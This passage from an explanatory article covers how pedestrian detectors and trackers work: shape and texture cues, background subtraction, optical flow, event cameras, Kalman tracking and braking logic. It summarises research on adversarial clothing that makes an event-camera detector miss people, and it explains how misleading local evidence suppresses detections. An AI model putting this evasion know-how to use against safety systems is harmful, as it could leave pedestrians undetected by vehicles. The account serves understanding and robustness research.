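| ResNet50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| Vision transformer trained with captions (CLIP) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

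The standard ResNet50 lost only a fifth of its accuracy without texture but almost three quarters without local shape. Burgert and colleagues concluded that these networks have no built-in texture bias and mostly use local shape. Their two ResNet50 rows have the same network layout, so the difference between them shows how much depends on training. Not all newer designs did better; EfficientNetV2, for example, kept 42 percent of its accuracy without local shape.

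Burgert and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their alterations weaken a cue without eliminating it; for example, some texture survives the smoothing filter. Shuffling adds artificial edges where the pieces meet, which may confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. Some of the newer networks had trained on images with missing or rearranged patches, so the test may have been easier for them. The human participants saw the images only briefly and chose from a short list of categories.

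The columns of the table are also hard to compare with one another, because nobody knows what strength of smoothing removes as much texture as a six-by-six shuffle removes shape. Comparisons within a column are safer because the alteration is the same throughout.

The same method gave different results on other kinds of images. A ResNet50 trained on aerial and satellite pictures depended much more on texture, and one trained on medical images depended more on colour. The percentages for everyday photographs therefore can't be applied to a pedestrian detector, which learns from street scenes.

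### Where the dispute stands

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports further faults in the first experiment. Many of the repainted pictures are hard to recognise. When networks could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet categories, they named the shape correctly in 4 percent of cases and the texture in 21 percent, on average. The shape share leaves out answers that match neither, so it is the same for a network that recognises 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures as for one that recognises 80 and 20 percent.

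Kim and colleagues built a new set of 6,000 pictures. Half of its categories have a distinctive shape, such as an hourglass, and half have a distinctive surface, such as a strawberry. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on this set, which is practically neutral, compared with 0.77 on the older test. They chose the categories to make both cues easy to recognise, so the new score, like the old one, is not a fixed property of the network. They also criticise Burgert and colleagues for not fully accounting for fine, low-level texture.

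*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether networks use the arrangement of parts. It uses sets of 16 square patches that form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network gets credit only if it names both correctly, which random guessing would achieve in fewer than 2 percent of cases. Of two vision transformers with nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, one trained on labels alone scored 24 percent and one trained on images with captions scored 78 percent. Training on repainted pictures, which greatly raises the shape share, hardly improved this score.

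A network can have a high shape share without using the layout of the whole object. This matters because researchers still judge some newer training methods by their shape share. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a rise from 0.34 to 0.90, close to the human figure. *The Shape of Events* (2026) more cautiously describes its result as only a shift in preference toward shape.

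Many image networks, and the standard ResNet50 in particular, get most of their information from small regions of a picture. Such a region may contain an eye, a shoe or a bit of striped cloth, and whether that counts as local shape or texture depends partly on the definition. Doshi and colleagues still describe today's networks as mainly using local texture, while Burgert and colleagues would call much of the same evidence local shape, so the disagreement is narrower than the paper titles suggest. The claim that image networks in general recognise things by texture alone no longer holds up.

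### What we know about person detectors

There is little evidence of which cues person detectors rely on. No published experiment seems to have removed outline and texture separately from pedestrians in street scenes and measured the effect on a current detector. The closest substitute is to compare the pedestrians that detectors find with those they miss.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* tests eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians in European cities, using labels that show which of 17 body joints were visible. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22 percent of the pedestrians on average. The miss rate rose by 21 percentage points when hips, knees or ankles were hidden, by 12 for shoulders, elbows or wrists, and by 5 for eyes, ears or nose.

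The comparison cannot establish that detectors mainly look for legs. A parked car that hides the ankles often hides the knees and hips too, and with them a large part of the person's outline. An eye, however, counts as hidden whenever someone faces away, which removes none of the outline. Testing whether the legs themselves or the amount of visible outline matters would require covering one body part at a time in the same images.

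Detectors also missed people with straight, closed legs about 7 percentage points more often than people with bent or spread legs, and people with straight arms 5 points more often than people with a bent elbow. Straight arms were three times as common as bent ones in these images, so rarity in this sample doesn't explain why detectors missed them more often. Bent or spread limbs may help detection by adding corners and gaps to the outline. The miss rate for people seen from the side was 3 points higher than for those seen from the front and 6 points higher than for those seen from behind, which matters because someone crossing the road is usually side-on to the car. All these differences remained when only larger figures were counted.

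Training also affects how much a detector depends on seeing a particular body part. For one small YOLO detector trained on everyday photographs, a hidden ankle raised the miss rate by about 33 percentage points. After further training on pedestrians, the increase was 21 points, although the overall miss rate at the same threshold rose from 20 to 23 percent.

### The background as evidence

A detector can also use what surrounds a person. People appear in some places, such as pavements, more often than in others, so the surroundings are useful evidence in ordinary scenes but misleading or missing in unusual ones.

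Son and colleagues tested the role of context in driving scenes by blanking out parts of the background. In one simulated street, a YOLO detector found three of four cars, but only one after they masked the road. In another test, a network lost more detections when they set its internal signals for the road to zero than when they did the same for the sky, especially for small vehicles. Most kinds of object in their real street images were strongly associated with the road. But a blanked-out road looks strange, so some of the loss may come from the alteration rather than the missing context. Their clearest examples also involve vehicles rather than pedestrians.

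*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) used a gentler method, placing an unchanged object in a photograph of another kind of place. Across five detectors, including two released recently, the number of missed objects rose by 90 to 227 percent. At the upper end, a detector that had missed 10 objects would miss about 33. False alarms and the total number of boxes both fell.

Their analysis suggests that the detectors missed objects mostly because they formed fewer usable candidates, not because they gave those objects low scores. If so, a lower confidence threshold would recover few of them. The pedestrian comparison looks different. ALFNet, one of its eight detectors, missed 34 percent of people at a threshold of 0.25 but only 7 percent when every box counted, however low its score. Many of the people missed at 0.25 did have a box, but it scored below the threshold.

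Detection worked best against moderately typical backgrounds and got worse as backgrounds became more or less typical than that. Zlotnikov and colleagues found the same pattern in unaltered photographs. The background test covered 30 classes, which they describe as vehicles, animals, furniture and outdoor objects, so its figures are not miss rates for pedestrians. In a separate test, rotating an object in place nearly doubled the misses on average. A person lying in the road might also be missed more often, though the rotation test mixed many kinds of object.

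### From one city's streets to another's

A detector that has learned cues that happen to work in its training images should do worse on images from elsewhere. *CityPersons* (2017) tested this by training the same detector on three collections of street images and running each version on six. The table gives the miss rate in percent, averaged over several levels of false alarms.

| Test images | Trained on Caltech | Trained on KITTI | Trained on CityPersons |
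| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caltech | 10 | 47 | 21 |
| KITTI | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| CityPersons | 47 | 51 | 13 |
| INRIA | 11 | 28 | 10 |
| ETH | 58 | 49 | 36 |
| TUD-Brussels | 43 | 45 | 37 |

A detector trained on Caltech, the Los Angeles street video, missed one pedestrian in ten there but almost half on CityPersons. Accuracy fell much less when a detector trained on CityPersons was tested on Caltech. One likely reason is that Caltech has less variety. According to *Recent Advances in Object Detection* (2018), it shows only about 1,300 different people, many in frame after frame, while CityPersons shows around 19,000. Some test collections are also harder than others, so a high miss rate in the table doesn't always mean that a detector transferred poorly.

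These figures are nearly ten years old, and recent ones for pedestrians are hard to find. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (2020) warned that existing detectors might be overfitting to a single dataset and recommended routinely testing them across datasets.

Newer work on other objects suggests that the problem persists. In *BMD-45* (2026), a study of vehicles in street-camera images, a current detector scored 0.838 out of a possible 1 after training on images from the same collection, but 0.336 after training on a different one. The second collection had 1.2 million boxes but only about 8,200 different vehicles. Training on more varied images does not always prevent such losses. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) found the largest losses when detectors trained on broad, general collections were used in one narrow setting, roughly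 as when a buyer installs an off-the-shelf detector on a station platform. Leaderboards can hide these losses. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out that the usual summary score mixes errors of position, class and confidence, and treats a missed critical object like any other error.

### How a small region can change the whole score

Dependence on local evidence matters because the detector gives one score to the whole person. Suppose, as a simplification, that $z$ is a sum of contributions from different regions:

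| Region | Contribution to $z$ |
| --- | --- |
| Legs and feet | +1.6 |
| Head and shoulders | +0.9 |
| Torso | +0.8 |
| Surroundings | +0.7 |
| Constant | −2.5 |

The total $z$ is 1.5, which gives a score of 0.82. If a low wall hides the legs, their contribution drops to zero, so $z$ falls to −0.1 and the score to 0.48. A system with a threshold of 0.25 still keeps the box.

Now suppose that the legs are visible but covered in something that the network associates with objects other than people, so they contribute −1.1. The rest of the body looks the same, but $z$ falls to −1.2 and the score to 0.23, and the system discards the box. Misleading evidence can therefore lower the score more than missing evidence. Real networks combine regions in more complicated ways, but most have no rule that limits how much one region can lower the total. The designer of an adversarial pattern can exploit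 this by searching for the surface that lowers the score most.

A local change in the image can also cause errors in the position of the detected box. If it shifts the edges of the predicted box far enough to one side, the box no longer counts as a match, even though its score is high. It can also raise the score of a badly placed box above that of a good one, and duplicate removal then deletes the good box.

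A detector that uses the whole body could still be fooled by a changed patch, because in a network that combines distant parts of the image, the patch can affect the calculation everywhere. Changing only the background can also suppress detections, as it did in an experiment by Saha and colleagues, cited by Zlotnikov and colleagues.

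## Finding a person by movement: background models, optical flow and event cameras

Outline detectors and most neural detectors process one image at a time, so they don't use movement. Movement is often the most obvious cue in a video, because people move while walls, hedges and litter bins mostly don't. Software can use this cue with very little computation when the camera is fixed, but doing so is much harder when the camera is on a car.

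### A running picture of the empty scene

Background subtraction compares each new frame with a model of the scene without people. The simplest model is a running average. For every pixel, the program stores a background brightness $B$ and updates it after each frame:

$$B(t) = (1-a)\,B(t-1) + a\,I(t)$$

$I(t)$ is the pixel's brightness in the current frame. The learning rate, $a$, is a small number that sets how fast the background adapts. If the current brightness differs from the background by more than a threshold, the program marks the pixel as foreground. Neighbouring foreground pixels form a silhouette, which the program can put a box around or pass on to gait recognition.

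Suppose someone in a dark coat stops on pale pavement. The coat differs from the pavement by 100 grey levels, the threshold is 30 and $a$ is 0.01. While the person stands still, the background moves one percent closer to the coat in every frame, so after $n$ frames the difference is

$$D(n) = 100 \times 0.99^n$$

After 120 frames, or 4.8 seconds at 25 frames a second, it drops below 30 and the person disappears from the program's output, although they are standing in plain view.

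When they walk on, the bare pavement counts as foreground, because the stored background has moved about 70 levels towards the coat. This person-shaped false detection, called a ghost, lasts another 85 frames, or 3.4 seconds. A parked car that drives off causes the same problem, and *ViBe*, a paper on a different background subtraction method, uses that case to show that the line between foreground and background is not always obvious.

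A smaller learning rate keeps the standing person visible for longer but makes the program slower to adapt to a change in light. The table shows the calculated results for the same threshold and frame rate.

| | $a = 0.01$ | $a = 0.001$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standing person fades after | 4.8 s | 48 s |
| False alarm after a sudden 50-level change in light lasts | 2 s | 20 s |
| Fastest steady change in light that causes no alarm | 7.5 levels per second | 0.75 levels per second |

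No value of $a$ solves both problems, because a single pixel that turns darker and stays darker looks the same whether a person or a cloud caused it. The program could instead stop updating any pixel that it marks as foreground. The standing person would then remain in the foreground permanently, but so would a newly delivered crate.

### Several backgrounds for one pixel

An average also fails where a pixel has two normal states. If a branch sways in front of the sky, the pixel might alternate between 60 for a leaf and 200 for the sky. The average settles near 130, and both leaf and sky differ from it by about 70, so the program marks the pixel as foreground in every frame.

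Stauffer and Grimson (1999), in *Adaptive background mixture models for real-time tracking*, solved this by storing several typical colours for each pixel. They described the pixel's recent history as a mixture of $K$ bell curves (Gaussian distributions), with $K$ between three and five:

$$P(X_t) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \omega_k \,\eta(X_t;\, \mu_k, \sigma_k)$$

$X_t$ is the pixel's current colour, and $\eta$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$. The weight $\omega_k$ is roughly the share of recent frames that this curve accounts for. The program handles each new frame as follows:

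1. It looks for a curve whose mean lies within 2.5 standard deviations of the new colour. If there is none, it replaces the least probable curve with a new one centred on that colour, with a large spread and a small weight.
2. It raises the weight of the matching curve and lowers the others, using $\omega_k \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\omega_k + \alpha M_k$, where $M_k$ is 1 for the match and 0 otherwise. It also moves the mean and spread of the matching curve slightly towards the new colour.
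3. It sorts the curves by $\omega_k/\sigma_k$, which puts frequent and steady colours first. It then goes down the list until the weights add up to more than a set share $T$, and treats those curves as background.

With a high enough $T$, both leaf and sky count as background, but a person whose coat matches either colour then goes undetected at that pixel. The matching threshold adapts to each pixel, which helps because shaded areas usually vary less than sunlit ones. Stauffer and Grimson note that with one threshold for the whole image, objects often disappear when they enter the shade.

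A person who stops moving still fades into the background. If the old background starts with nearly all the weight, $\alpha$ is 0.01 and $T$ is 0.7, its weight falls below 0.7 after 36 frames, and the coat then joins the background. This happens sooner than with the running average, so a mixture model needs a smaller learning rate to keep people visible for the same time. But it recovers much faster because it keeps the old colour. If the person leaves after standing for 12 seconds, the ghost lasts about 1.2 seconds with these settings, compared with 4.6 seconds for the running average.

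Stauffer and Grimson ran their system almost continuously for 16 months, outdoors, through rain and snow. In one ten-minute test, it tracked all 33 cars and 34 people that entered the scene, although it twice counted two people walking in contact as one. It distinguished cars from people by the proportions of the moving region. This worked in that scene, but proportions alone don't establish what an upright moving region is.

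### Shadows, trees, clouds and a shaking pole

A shadow moves with the person and darkens the pavement, so the silhouette includes it. Long shadows can also join two people into one region. Stauffer and Grimson left shadows in because, on bright days, shadows and the shaded sides of dark objects both came out black in their images, so removing the shadows would also have cut pieces off dark objects.

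They found that their model coped with swaying branches and rippling water, but Dalley, Migdal and Grimson later wrote in *Background Subtraction for Temporally Irregular Dynamic Textures* that the standard mixture model performs poorly on these. Both may be right. A mixture can learn the colours of leaf and sky if both return often, but an occasional gust brings colours that the pixel has not shown recently, and the model treats them as foreground.

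Sudden changes in light from fast-moving clouds or floodlights are harder still. After a quick change in cloud cover, Stauffer and Grimson's system needed 10 to 20 seconds to settle. *Wallflower*, by Toyama, Krumm and colleagues, added a check of the whole frame that detects sudden global changes and swaps in a more suitable background. A cloud and a coat cannot be told apart from one pixel, but a pedestrian rarely changes the entire image at once. *Smooth Background Maintenance with Markov Random Fields* (Schindler and Wang, 2006) lists two further difficulties: people who look like the background, and scenes that are never empty, so that the program has no clean image to start from.

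Wang, Jodoin and colleagues built a widely used test for these problems. Wang, Jodoin and colleagues (2014), in *CDnet 2014*, expanded an existing collection of videos in which people had marked the moving pixels by hand. The usual score is the F-measure, which combines precision and recall, here counted in pixels:

$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

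The table compares an older method, whose scores come from the Italian research institute ICAR-CNR, with a neural network from *Thinking from Another Side of the Box* (2026). The network processes slices through the video that run along the time axis, instead of ordinary frames.

| Type of video | Older method | Neural network, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy scenes | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Shadows | 0.77 | 0.98 |
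| Camera shake | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Thermal camera | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Moving background | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Objects that stop and start | 0.58 | 0.97 |

The older method did worst on objects that stop and start, including people who stop and stand still. The network seems to have nearly solved this problem, and its lowest scores were for low frame rates (0.84) and night (0.88). But it was trained scene by scene, which is a big advantage over a program that has to work on a newly installed camera. *SAEN-BGS* (Zhang, Li and Liu, 2025) still lists changing light, shifts in camera angle and swaying trees as unsolved problems for neural background subtraction.

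Pixel-by-pixel comparison can fail completely when the camera shakes. Alve and Siddique (2024), in *Smart Surveillance*, tested programs that decide when a fixed camera should record. They used seven clips containing 27 events and measured how much of the empty footage each program stored. On steady video, the programs that relied on movement alone kept 36 to 89 percent of the empty frames. When they shifted each frame at random by up to four pixels, simple frame comparison kept 100 percent and a modern mixture model kept 97 percent. Programs that used a neural person-and-vehicle detector stayed below 29 percent. Even perfect decisions would have kept 26 percent, because the recorder also saves a few seconds around each event.

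The methods failed more by keeping useless footage than by missing events, and all of them kept at least 93 percent of the frames with events. Seven clips are a small sample and the shake was simulated, but the result still weakens the main argument for background subtraction, that it takes little computation. Running the neural detector on every eighth frame took 9.8 milliseconds of processor time per frame, compared with 7.9 for the mixture model, and kept 99.7 percent of the frames with events.

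### Measuring movement from a moving camera

A car has no fixed background to subtract. Its software can instead estimate optical flow, the distance and direction that each image point moved between two frames. The usual assumption is that a point keeps its brightness as it moves by $u$ pixels horizontally and $v$ vertically:

$$I(x, y, t) = I(x+u,\; y+v,\; t+1)$$

For small movements, this gives the optical flow equation

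$$I_x u + I_y v + I_t = 0$$

where $I_x$ and $I_y$ are the horizontal and vertical brightness gradients and $I_t$ is the change in brightness at the pixel from one frame to the next. Take the upright edge of a trouser leg, where brightness rises by 20 levels per pixel from left to right and does not change vertically. If the pixel gets 40 levels darker, then $20u - 40 = 0$, so the edge has moved two pixels to the right. The vertical movement $v$ has dropped out of the equation, and any value fits.

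This is the aperture problem. Someone who watches a long straight edge through a small hole can see it move sideways but cannot see it slide along its own length. One equation cannot determine two unknowns, so programs combine the equations from a small neighbourhood. A window of 5 by 5 pixels gives 25 equations. If it contains a corner, such as the tip of a shoe, the equations determine both $u$ and $v$. If it contains only the straight edge, all 25 equations constrain only the movement across the edge, and $v$ remains unknown. Dalal, Triggs and Schmid, in *Human Detection Using Oriented Histograms of Flow and Appearance*, added a small damping term that keeps the calculation stable in such places and in effect assumes no movement along the edge.

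The brightness assumption fails too, for instance when headlights sweep across a coat. The measured flow then describes the moving light, not the person.

Even perfect flow mixes the pedestrian's movement with the car's. When the camera turns, nearby image points shift by almost the same amount, whatever their distance. When the car drives forward, stationary points move outwards from the point it is heading for, and near ones move faster. A point $x$ pixels to the side of that centre and $Z$ metres ahead moves at

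$$u = \frac{xV}{Z}$$

pixels per second if the car's speed is $V$. With the camera from the earlier braking example (focal length 1,000 pixels) and a speed of 55 km/h, a lamp post 30 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right appears 100 pixels from the centre and drifts outwards at about 51 pixels a second. Suppose a pedestrian at the same spot walks towards the road at 5 km/h. The walking alone would move them inwards at 46 pixels a second. The two movements nearly cancel, and the pedestrian drifts outwards by only 5 pixels a second, or a sixth of a pixel per frame.

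To recover the pedestrian's own motion, the program has to calculate how a stationary object at the same place would have moved in the image and subtract that motion. This requires the car's speed and rotation and the distance to the object. In the example, a 10 percent error in distance changes the result of 46 pixels a second by about 5, which is tolerable. The same error matters more for slower walkers and for objects nearer the side of the image.

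### Why the person in danger seems to stand still

The near-cancellation in this example comes from the geometry of a collision. A pedestrian who is $X$ metres to the side and $Z$ metres ahead appears at $x = fX/Z$. If both keep a constant speed and are going to meet, $X$ and $Z$ shrink in proportion and reach zero together. Their ratio therefore stays equal to the ratio of the walking speed $v_p$ to the car's speed $V$:

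$$x = f\,\frac{v_p}{V}$$

Nothing in this formula changes as the car approaches. In the American braking test with a mannequin walking at 5 km/h in front of a car at 60 km/h, the mannequin stays about 83 pixels from the centre of the image all the way to the impact. (This assumes that the middle of the car would hit it. If a corner would, the mannequin drifts sideways in the last moments.)

A bystander standing safely on the pavement four metres to the side starts at the same position in the image when the car is 48 metres away. The bystander is 167 pixels from the centre when the car is 24 metres away, and has left a 640-pixel-wide image before the car is within 12 metres. An alarm that responded to sideways movement in the image would therefore go off for the bystander but not for the person about to be hit.

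The person on a collision course still grows in the image. An adult is about 38 pixels tall at 48 metres, 75 at 24 and 150 at 12. But at 48 metres the height grows by less than half a pixel per frame, which is hard to measure from two frames. The background also slides past behind the person, and their legs keep swinging, so differences in movement between neighbouring parts of the image are a better cue than movement alone.

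### Combining shape and movement in one detector

In *Detecting Pedestrians Using Patterns of Motion and Appearance* (2003), Viola, Jones and Snow described what they believed was the first detector to combine movement and appearance. They designed it for fixed surveillance cameras and avoided optical flow, which was too slow at the time. The program subtracts one frame from the next, then repeats the subtraction with the second frame shifted slightly up, down, left and right. The shift that best lines up the walker with their earlier position leaves the smallest difference, which shows roughly which way they are moving.

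Simple filters then compare the brightness of rectangular areas, either in these difference images or in the original frame. A training program selected the most useful filters from more than 54,000 candidates, and four of the first five it selected used movement. One of them compares the edge of the window with its interior, where a walking person causes more change. A chain of increasingly complex classifiers rejects most windows after a few comparisons. The detector processed about four frames a second and found people as small as 20 by 15 pixels.

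Viola and colleagues compared the combined detector with a version trained on the same scenes without movement. On one test video, the two were nearly equal. On the second, when both found 80 percent of pedestrians, the combined detector made one false alarm in about 400,000 windows and the still-image version made one in 15,000. They attribute the difference to trees and grass in the second video, whose fine detail can resemble a person in a still image. Two test videos are too few to show much about the typical gain, but the results suggest that movement helps most where the background is cluttered.

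Differences between successive frames are a poor measure of human movement when the camera moves. Three years later, Dalal and colleagues dealt with this by using differences in optical flow between neighbouring parts of the image. Suppose a shin moves three pixels to the right and the thigh above it one pixel. If the camera turns and adds five pixels to both, the flow becomes eight and six pixels, but the difference is still two. The program collects these differences in histograms by direction and adds them to the gradient histograms described earlier. Taking differences cancels most of the effect of camera rotation. The effect of driving forward partly remains, because it depends on distance. This can help the program, since a jump in distance usually coincides with the outline of the body.

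The test material came from feature films with moving cameras and included only upright people who were fully or almost fully visible. Adding movement information cut false alarms by about a factor of ten, to one in 20,000 windows at a miss rate of 8 percent. Every detector did about ten times worse on a second, harder set of films, but their ranking stayed the same. On still photographs, where all flow was zero, the combined detector did no worse than the one without movement, so it did not depend on people walking.

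Dalal and colleagues first used an optical flow algorithm that produces smooth, accurate flow but takes 15 seconds per frame. Their own simple method took one second and was visibly less accurate, yet it reduced false alarms in the combined detector by more than a factor of three. They suspect that smoothing blurs the movement of thin limbs into that of their surroundings. So a flow method that is accurate on average over the whole image may be a bad choice for finding pedestrians.

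### The rhythm of the legs

Two frames can show that something is moving like a leg, but not that it keeps doing so. Other methods look for the repetition in walking. The program follows a moving object, scales its image to a constant size and compares the images over time:

$$S(t_1, t_2) = \sum_{x,y} \left| O_{t_1}(x,y) - O_{t_2}(x,y) \right|$$

$O_t$ is the scaled image of the object at time $t$. For someone walking, $S$ falls whenever the legs return to a similar position. At two steps a second, this happens about every 15 frames in a video shot at 30 frames per second. A rolling car's outline has no such regular pattern.

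Cutler and Davis described a well-known system of this kind in 2000. According to Viola and colleagues, it works directly on small, poor-quality images without having to locate the legs first. Viola and colleagues expected such long-term analysis to produce fewer false alarms than their own two-frame method, and suggested using it to check detections.

The waiting time is a drawback for a car, because two full repetitions take a second at this walking pace, about half the time available in the most demanding braking test. Someone who is standing, riding a scooter or using a wheelchair may show no leg rhythm, so its absence is not evidence that no person is there. The method also cannot start until the program has followed the object for several frames, and it fails if the box jumps around too much.

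### What current systems take from several frames

Most general-purpose detectors, including the YOLO family, still process each frame separately. A tracker then links the boxes across frames, which adds information about movement. Alve and Siddique's results help explain why this is often good enough for surveillance. People usually stay in view for many frames, so a detector that examines only one frame in eight misses very few events.

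Many newer research systems for driving keep the network's feature maps from earlier frames, shift them to allow for the car's own movement and combine them with the current ones. The network can then estimate speed directly and may retain some evidence of a pedestrian who has just gone behind a parked van. It learns which changes over time are useful, just as it does with shapes, and it is equally hard to find out what it has learned. It could be using the swing of the legs, the growth of the outline or just the appearance of the same coat in more than one frame.

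### Events instead of frames

A fixed event camera records almost nothing from a stationary background, so the software does not need a background model. But it also records almost nothing from a person who stands still, so standing people remain hard to detect.

Detectors for these cameras usually convert the events back into something like images. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors*, describe the conversion used by RVT, a leading detector. The program divides a short interval, from $t_1$ to $t_2$, into $B$ time bins and assigns each event at time $t_i$ to bin

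$$\tau_i = \left\lfloor \frac{t_i - t_1}{t_2 - t_1}\, B \right\rfloor$$

With ten bins and separate counts for brighter and darker, each interval becomes a stack of 20 images. If the interval were 50 milliseconds long, each bin would cover 5 milliseconds, and an event at 12 milliseconds would go into the third bin. RVT then processes the stack with a neural network that also carries over information from earlier intervals.

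Since the contour of a moving person dominates such data and colour is missing, one might expect clothing to matter less. Lin and colleagues tested whether it can still defeat the detector. They had full access to the network of one version, RVT-B, and searched in simulation for a clothing surface that minimised the sum of two of its outputs:

$$\min \left( f_{\text{obj}} + f_{\text{cls}} \right)$$

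The first output is a score for how likely the box is to contain any object, and the second is a score for how likely that object is to be a pedestrian. An attack counted as successful if the detector failed to find the person in a short sequence of events. In simulation, at a confidence threshold of 0.25, the best design succeeded in 63 percent of sequences. Plain or randomly patterned clothing caused at most 5 percent of such failures, so a strong pattern alone does not explain the effect. Further tests suggested that the detector relied most on the legs.

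Lin and colleagues then used a real event camera to record people wearing a physical version. The table shows the percentage of sequences in which the detector missed the person.

| Confidence threshold | Two ordinary outfits, indoors | Adversarial clothing, indoors | Adversarial clothing, outdoors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0 and 0 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 0 and 0 | 37.9 | 21.6 |
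| 0.25 | 4.3 and 0 | 74.3 | 46.0 |

The indoor average precision with the adversarial clothing was 0.0 percent at all four thresholds, even though lowering the threshold appears to defeat the attack almost completely. Presumably the few boxes that matched the person scored lower than many false ones, so an operator who lowered the threshold would miss fewer people but get more false alarms.

The clothing clearly had an effect indoors, but the detector was already working badly. Its average precision for people in ordinary clothes was only 9 to 19 percent in the real recordings, against 40 to 51 percent for the plain and random clothing in simulation. It had learned from recordings made by a different camera, mounted on cars, which may explain part of the drop. A detector that matched the camera better might be harder to fool. The outdoor test has a more basic weakness. Lin and colleagues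 report no ordinary outfit for comparison, so we can't tell how many of the 46 percent the detector would have missed anyway.

The samples are also small. The 1,400 images of each outfit make about 140 sequences of ten, and consecutive sequences of the same person resemble each other. The camera stood still throughout, so the experiment does not show whether the attack would work better or worse against a camera in a moving car.

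Still, the indoor result shows that clothing can fool a sensor that detects movement, because the edges printed on clothes move with the wearer.

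## Following a person from frame to frame, and deciding to act

A detector outputs a set of boxes for each frame but does not link a person's box to that person's box in the previous frame. A tracker makes these links and uses the linked boxes to estimate each person's speed and direction.

### Predict, match, update

*Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (Bewley, Ge and colleagues, 2016) describes a tracker that uses only the position and size of the boxes. For each person, it stores the box's centre, area and proportions, and how fast the centre and area are changing. It assumes that these speeds stay the same from one frame to the next.

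Suppose the centre of a pedestrian's box is 200 pixels from the left edge of the image and moves 3 pixels to the right per frame. The tracker predicts 203 for the next frame, but the detector then puts the box at 207. Either number may be off, because the pedestrian may have sped up or the detector may have misplaced the box. The Kalman filter, a method from 1960, combines the two:

$$x = \hat{x} + K(z - \hat{x}), \qquad K = \frac{P}{P + R}$$

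Here $\hat{x}$ is the predicted position and $z$ is the detected one. $P$ measures how uncertain the prediction is, and $R$ measures how inaccurate the detector's boxes usually are. If $P$ is 4 and $R$ is 12, then $K$ is 0.25 and the new position is 204. The filter also raises the estimated speed a little, because the pedestrian moved farther than predicted. The larger $R$ is, the closer the track stays to its own prediction rather than to the detected position.

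Before this update, the tracker has to match boxes to tracks, usually by how much each new box overlaps each predicted one. Take two people walking close together, with these overlaps:

| | Box 1 | Box 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Track A | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Track B | 0.55 | 0.10 |

The Hungarian algorithm finds the combination of pairs with the highest total overlap. It gives box 2 to track A and box 1 to track B, for a total of 1.05. Taking the best single pair first would give box 1 to A and leave B with a box that hardly fits, for a total of 0.70. After matching, the tracker rejects any pair that overlaps by less than a set minimum.

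Some trackers use more than overlap. *Online and Real-Time Tracking in a Surveillance Scenario* (2021) adds the distance between box and track and a comparison of the person's appearance. Comparing appearance helps in a crowd, but it also means that clothing can affect tracking as well as detection.

The tracking step needs little computing power. Bewley and colleagues ran theirs at 260 frames a second on one processor core. The detector affects the result far more than the tracking step does. When they replaced an older detector with a neural one, their tracking score, which starts at 100 and subtracts misses, false alarms and identity changes, rose from 15 to 34. Even the better detector found only half the people in those videos.

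### When a track begins and ends

A box that matches no track may show a new person or a litter bin. The tracker therefore starts a provisional track and confirms it only after several matches. It deletes a track after a set number of consecutive frames without a match. Bewley and colleagues deleted tracks after a single missed frame, because assuming constant speed predicts real movement badly. If the person reappears, they get a new identity.

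Other systems wait much longer. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) uses settings recommended in earlier work. At 30 frames a second, the tracker creates a track only after detecting an object in six frames in a row, and deletes it after 60 frames in a row without a detection.

The effect of these rules is easy to calculate if every frame is independent. If the detector finds a person in a share $p$ of the frames, the chance that a given run of 60 frames contains no detection is $(1-p)^{60}$. The average wait for six hits in a row, in frames, is

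$$\frac{1 - p^6}{(1-p)\,p^6}$$

| Share of frames with a detection | Chance of losing the track in a given run of 60 | Average wait for a new track |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | practically zero | 9 frames (0.3 s) |
| 50% | practically zero | 126 frames (4.2 s) |
| 10% | 0.2% | about 10 hours |
| 2% | 30% | practically for ever |

A tracker with these settings can keep tracking a person whom the detector misses nine times out of ten. But it would almost never have started a track for that person, so the long memory only helps with people whom the detector found reliably at some earlier point. The 0.2 percent applies to a single run of 60 frames. A full minute of video contains many such runs, and the chance of losing the person at least once in that minute is about one in four.

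Real misses are not independent. Suppose a pedestrian spends half the time under street lamps, where the detector finds them in 20 percent of frames, and half in shade, where it never does. The average is still 10 percent, but every two-second stretch of shade ends the track. The real chance of losing the track is therefore probably higher than 0.2 percent.

Longer memory can also make a car brake when no one is in the road. If someone walking at 5 km/h stops at the kerb just as the detector loses them, the track keeps moving, and two seconds later its predicted position is 2.8 metres into the road.

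### From a track to the brakes

In its simplest form, the braking decision takes the distance $Z$ to the pedestrian and the car's speed $V$, and calculates the time until the car gets there. It then calculates how far to the side the pedestrian will be at that moment:

$$T = \frac{Z}{V}, \qquad y = X - v_p T$$

$X$ is the pedestrian's current distance from the car's centreline and $v_p$ is their walking speed towards it. In the earlier example, a pedestrian 30 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side walks towards the road at 5 km/h as a car approaches at 55 km/h. The car arrives in just under two seconds, when the pedestrian will be 0.3 metres from its centreline, directly in front of the car.

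If the tracker has just started a new track and its sideways speed is still zero, the same formula puts the pedestrian 3 metres away, which counts as safe. If the estimated speed is too low by half a metre per second, the formula gives 1.3 metres, which is outside the width of an ordinary car. In both cases the car doesn't brake, even though the detector has drawn a perfect box around the pedestrian.

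### Corrupting the predicted motion

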